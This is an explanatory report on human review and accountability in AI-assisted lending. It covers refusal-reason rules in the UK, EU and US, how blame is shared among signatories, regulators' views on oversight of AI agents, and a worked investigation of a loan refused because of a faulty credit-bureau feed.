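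Clearer rules seem necessary, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported that the ICO expected to publish final guidance in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

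### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether or not a person reviewed the application. A lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses a consumer loan, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

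The July 2026 amendment to Regulation B kept the duty to give reasons. US guidance on model risk does not replace this duty, so a validated model can still produce an unlawful refusal letter.

Each system gives applicants protection that the others may not. An American applicant gets reasons for a refusal even after a careful human review, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not give her a right to ask for human intervention. A European consumer can ask for it under the new directive. A British applicant can ask for it under data protection law only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

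A human reviewer does affect what an American refusal letter must contain. Regulation B's official commentary explains where the reasons must come from when a lender combines a scorecard with human judgement. At the invented lender, the rules would work as follows:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The model puts the risk at 16% and the lender refuses on that basis | Facts that the model scored |
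| The model puts the risk at 5%, but a reviewer refuses | Facts that the reviewer considered |
| The model puts the risk at 9%, in the referral band, and a reviewer refuses | Both |

### How an unrecorded override makes the reasons false

Suppose an applicant has a predicted risk of 9%, just below the lender's break-even point. The factors that raise her predicted risk most are her heavy credit-card use and her having spent only eight months in her current job. The reviewer sees from her bank statements that she pays £400 a month to another lender, a debt that isn't on her credit file. He decides that she can't afford a second loan and refuses it, but leaves the reason blank.

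The letter software uses only what the model recorded, so the letter gives the applicant's card use and short time in the job as the reasons for refusal. She pays off her cards, waits a year and applies again. Another reviewer refuses her because of the same £400, which decided her first application but was left out of the letter. The £400 may have been payments on her mother's loan that were about to end, but she never had a chance to say so.

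The lender could not correct the letter later by rerunning the model, because the debt was not among the model's inputs. Six months later, the reviewer may not remember the case, and any explanation he gives could be a guess. Only a record made at the time of the decision can show why he refused.

A reviewer can also make a refusal letter false without overriding the model. Suppose the model recommends refusing a man a loan because of missed payments. The reviewer disregards those payments, which the man has explained, but refuses the loan because two payslips show different employers. If the system asks for a reason code only after an override, the letter would still cite the missed payments.

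The lender should therefore require reviewers to enter a reason for every refusal they make, and hold the letter until they do. The reason codes used in the letter need to be specific enough for the applicant to know what to check, such as "debt missing from the credit file" rather than "reviewer's observation".

A compliance officer could also check 50 refusal letters a month against their files. If five letters give reasons that the files don't support, the best estimate is that 190 of the 1,900 refusal letters sent each month have the same fault, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. An EU lender needs the same check, because the Consumer Credit Directive lets a consumer ask for an explanation even when the reviewer did a thorough job.

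## Who is accountable for an approved recommendation

An applicant whose refusal letter gives a false reason can complain to the lender. Several people at the lender signed something that led to that letter, and each can blame the others. It helps to separate three kinds of responsibility.

| Responsibility | Who bears it | What breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | The firm | An unlawful decision or letter, whichever employee caused it |
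| Duty for the system | The managers who approve and run it | Failing to take reasonable steps to find, limit or stop its faults |
| Duty for one judgment | The case reviewer | Deciding carelessly on the evidence available |

One event can breach some of these duties and not others. If a reviewer with plenty of time ignores an employer's letter, the reviewer has failed, but the managers may have done everything they should. If the lender's old computer system recorded defaults as repaid loans, no reviewer could have spotted the error from an application, and the managers have to explain why nobody checked the records against the original files. In both cases the firm has to answer to the customer.

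### A test for holding a signatory to account

A signature shows that somebody agreed to something, but not that they were at fault when it went wrong. Before blaming a signatory, a firm could ask three questions:

- Could they have known of the fault, from evidence they had or should have asked for?
- Did they have the time and the authority to refuse?
- If they had objected, would somebody with the power to act have listened?

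The first two parts of the test overlap with what regulators already ask of human reviewers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft, describes oversight as meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The third part comes from cases like AEGON's, where senior managers launched a fund despite a risk employee's warning. The employee easily passes the test, but the senior managers fail it because they had the warning and the power to delay the launch.

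The first question is what a person could have known, rather than what they did know, because otherwise the safest way to avoid blame would be to read nothing. A chief risk officer who signs without opening the validator's report could still have known what was in it.

When reviewers lack what they need to do a proper review, responsibility should move to whoever could have provided it. If they have four minutes for a review that takes 20, the head of lending is responsible for the errors they had no time to find. If the head of lending asked for more staff and the chief executive refused, the two share responsibility, because the head of lending could still have declined to release the model. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for senior people, who have more control over their own workload.

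The third question is the hardest to answer because it is about something that didn't happen. The best evidence is how the firm treated earlier objections. If staff raised 20 concerns last year and none got a reply, it is hard to blame someone for not raising another.

### The person at the end as a crumple zone

The main objection to a final human sign-off is that the person who signs off takes the blame for a system they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while in Elish's version the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but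 not whether it had closed, and the operators still got much of the blame.

A loan officer who sees only a model's score and its main reason is in a similar position. Ben Green, who ran the loan-prediction experiment with Chen, made a broader version of the argument about governments. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

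"Humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", means using the presence of a person to make a system look safer than it is. Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". It fits a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back, while a person can watch and adjust. A deployed decision system has no such feedback. A lender's reviewer who refuses an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid.

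The law can reward humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had an incentive to say that a person was in the loop without explaining what that person did.

The paper also cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and when the AI system alone was better than the person. This is a demanding standard, and the people in Green and Chen's experiment also fell short of it even though the model's advice helped them. *Humanwashing* is mainly an argument about language and reports no experiment of its own. A bank could stop using the word "loop" and still have its staff approve recommendations in five seconds.

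Its most useful suggestion is to ask what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether any evidence shows it. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, helps with the first question by listing the roles a person can play. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, justify the decision, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down or bear liability. These roles call for different skills and powers. A lender that employs someone to listen to refused applicants shouldn't blame that person for missing a fault in the scorecard's code. If the lender can't name any role except bearing liability, Elish's objection applies in full.

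In other cases, the objection has good answers. Removing the reviewer would also remove the only check on facts that the form leaves out. Blame also doesn't have to stay with the last person to sign off, because under the three questions it goes back to whoever set the conditions.

Green proposes institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the proposal. The lender could require similar evidence before each release by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. If they catch only 20%, the head of lending cannot count their review as an important safeguard. Public approval is harder to copy because a private lender has no public vote. Its board and validator can challenge the proposal, but the lender pays both of them, so an outside supervisor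 still has to review it.

### What regulators disagree about

Financial regulators took different positions on human review in 2026. Industry participants had already warned the Bank of England that human review was under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). In *Agents of change*, a June speech, the Bank's deputy governor said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) called the speech a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

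Breeden was speaking about autonomous agents that trade and make payments. Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that Bank of England and FSB executives consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI in general. The executives want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they had the technology.

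The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for EU banks, puts more weight on the checks themselves. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said when a bank uses AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points, not only at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). Her colleague Alain Otaegui said even highly automated work, such as verifying customers' identities, needs at least minimal human-on-the-loop oversight.

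The two views are compatible if a named manager is responsible for the whole process and decides where the checks go. Suppose the lender's memo writer has five steps, from scanning documents to drafting the memo, and handles 10,000 applications a month. Checking every output for two minutes would take

10,000 × 5 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1,667 hours

or about 12 full-time reviewers. Checking a random 100 outputs at each step takes about 17 hours. If the scanner misreads 3% of payslips, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). The manager can then fix the scanner.

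Checking a sample of files protects later applicants more than applicants whose files nobody checked, so the lender still needs to review referred cases and disputed refusals individually. If the EBA wants a person to check every result at every step, its view conflicts with the Bank of England's, at least where volumes are high, but Merkeviciute's remarks do not include such a requirement.

In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses of AI, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB also gives boards and senior managers the job of setting and overseeing a firm's overall approach to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

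Either approach needs people who can do the checking. Insurance Journal reports that HSBC is considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices, where much of this checking happens. A manager who approves such cuts should have to recalculate how much time each remaining reviewer has per case.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain already makes named people responsible for the system. Under the Senior Managers regime, a firm divides its main areas of business among senior managers, whom the FCA must approve. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. Mills argues that this could restrain firms in a race to adopt AI, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of growth, while an individual remains personally accountable.

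The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, see no need for a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, but it doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. At the invented lender, the head of lending would still answer for how the scorecard treats applicants. Reviewers have personal duties too, because the conduct rule about delivering good outcomes for retail customers covers other staff as well as senior managers.

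Mills finds that the regime works well while AI recommends and a person decides, although the person may need to challenge the output effectively. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares actions for approval, and harder still when AI acts and a person only monitors. Senior managers may then struggle to show they had meaningful control. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change who is accountable, but many respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

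To illustrate the uncertainty, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves a tool that tested well, despite advice that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts decision times from a month to two days. In 95% of cases customers get the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable.

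The manager's accountability depends largely on what they do after approving the tool. If it handles 8,000 applications a month, it fails 400 people in the first month and 2,400 in six months. Approving it may have been reasonable, but leaving it unchanged for those six months is much harder to defend, because regulators can act against a manager who lets a breach continue as well as one who fails to prevent it.

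In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA has ruled out new AI regulations and prefers to rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. Its October publication contains 20 short case studies and covers tools that staff use to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review reports that good practice includes senior managers seeking the information and expertise they need to understand AI risks in their area.

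Firms should also be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The publication creates no new expectations and its examples are illustrative, so the manager in Addleshaw Goddard's example would still have to argue the case. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses, which would also give managers less scope to keep problems private.

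A firm could go further and name one person for every AI agent. The FSB's June draft comes close to this by suggesting that firms give each agent its own identifier and record which staff are responsible at each stage of its life. This would stop agents from running without an owner. But if one manager owns 30 agents that each take 5,000 actions a month, nobody can expect that manager to have judged all 150,000 actions. The manager can still answer for what the agents may do, when they need approval and how quickly someone can stop them.

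Naming an owner for each agent also leaves no one accountable for errors that arise between agents. If four agents handle one application and two of the agents use different definitions of income, the result may be wrong even though each owner can show that their agent worked as intended. Someone therefore has to be accountable for the whole process as well.

### Why buying a model does not transfer responsibility

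Under the FCA's approach, firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The MAS in Singapore takes the same view, which also appears in a handbook from MindForge, an industry consortium it convened, according to Fintech News Singapore. The applicant borrows from the lender and usually has no contract with the company that supplied the lender's model. The supplier also doesn't choose the lender's cut-offs, train its reviewers or write its refusal letters.

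A contract can still shift some of the cost to the supplier. Suppose a supplier's faulty update leads the lender to pay applicants £90,000 in compensation, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £50,000. The lender recovers £50,000 and bears the other £40,000. It also has to find the affected applicants and explain to the regulator why it didn't notice the fault.

Firms fairly complain that they cannot always inspect what they buy. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members list limited transparency from suppliers among the recurring problems with generative AI. Addleshaw Goddard says that detailed checks on a "black box" product may not be realistic. The FSB's draft suggests contracts that give firms rights to information and audits, along with model cards, which are suppliers' summaries of a model's data, uses and limits. It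 notes that these tools generally aren't tailored to finance.

A lender can test a supplier's product on its own past loan applications without seeing the code, and can limit what it uses the product for. The Straits Times report on Singapore's guidelines says firms should assess a product's transparency and explainability, as well as their own contingency plans, before deciding to use it. If a manager can't get enough information to trust a product with loan recommendations, the reasonable step is to use it for something less important or not to buy it.

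### What a decision record should contain

The three questions can be answered fairly only if the lender stored the evidence when it made the decision. For each application, the decision record should contain:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every input as the model received it, with its source | Whether the data were right |
| Versions of the model, data feeds and cut-offs | Whether the system was the one that managers had approved |
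| Prediction, recommendation and main reasons | What the model contributed |
| What the reviewer's screen displayed, and which documents they opened | What the reviewer could have known |
| Time spent, and the number of cases waiting | Whether the reviewer had enough time |
| Reviewer's name, delegated authority and provisional view | Who decided, and whether they could refuse |
| Final decision, reason code and letter | Whether the applicant got the true reason |
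| Related warnings from staff, and any replies | Whether anyone would have listened |

For a system that writes text, the lender should add the version of the prompt, the passages the system retrieved and its original draft.

The FSB's draft also asks firms to document each use of AI, much like the inventories that OSFI and the MAS expect. Each applicant's decision record can give the number of the approval the model was running under, rather than repeat all this documentation. An investigator can then look up who signed the approval and on what conditions.

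Reviewers who think managers will judge them on the time they spend may leave files open while they do something else. The lender should therefore use recorded times mainly to find overloaded teams, and use planted errors to measure how carefully reviewers read.

### Tracing one refused loan

Suppose a bus driver applies for £6,000 while the lender is using its new scorecard for half of its applications. The model gives him a 12% probability of default, so his case goes to a reviewer, who refuses the loan. The letter cites a recent missed payment. He has never missed one, and sends in his credit report to prove it. The lender opens the decision record and finds the following:

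| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Input | "Months since last missed payment" is 0 |
| Data feed | Credit bureau feed, version 8; the release approval names version 7 |
| Model | Scorecard 3.1, the approved version |
| Reviewer's screen | Main reason: "missed payment this month" |
| Documents opened | Application form and payslip, but not the bank statements |
| Time spent | Five minutes, which was also that week's average |
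| Warnings | Another reviewer reported a similar case a week earlier; the IT help desk closed the report without replying |

The old feed left the field blank for people who had never missed a payment. The new one enters a zero for customers of one bank, and the model treats zero as a payment missed this month.

The investigator starts with the data approval, which was sound because the training records have blanks in the right places. Next, the validator reruns scorecard 3.1 on the driver's application with the field blank. The prediction falls to 5%, low enough for the model to recommend approval. The trained model also works the way the chief risk officer approved.

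The lender stopped following its deployment sign-off. The bureau had announced the new feed by email three weeks in advance, but the model owner filed the message as routine. A supplier's update should have led the lender to review its approvals of the model and the deployment again. The release approval also required the lender to stop the rollout if average review time fell below six minutes. The average had fallen to five, and the head of lending, who received that figure every week, let the rollout continue.

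The reviewer's individual sign-off was also wrong, so the investigator applies the three questions to her. She could have found the error, because the bank statements showed the driver's card payments leaving on time. She had the authority to approve £6,000 on her own. But she didn't have time for a proper review, and the head of lending could have given it to her. If she had been given 20 minutes and still not opened the statements, she would be accountable for this refusal, though not for the faulty feed.

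The model owner could have known about the feed from the email and had the authority to stop the model without anyone's permission. The head of lending could have known about the rushed reviews and also had the power to act. These two therefore bear most of the responsibility inside the lender. If the record had included only the score, the decision and the reviewer's name, the reviewer would probably have taken the blame for both of them.

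The lender owes the driver a new decision and a corrected letter, whatever it recovers from the bureau. It can also search its records for everyone else from the same bank whom it scored with version 8. Suppose it finds and rescores 160 people, and the recommendation changes for 70, including 45 it had refused. It should contact those 45 without waiting for complaints, since most of them cannot know that the reason in their letter was false.
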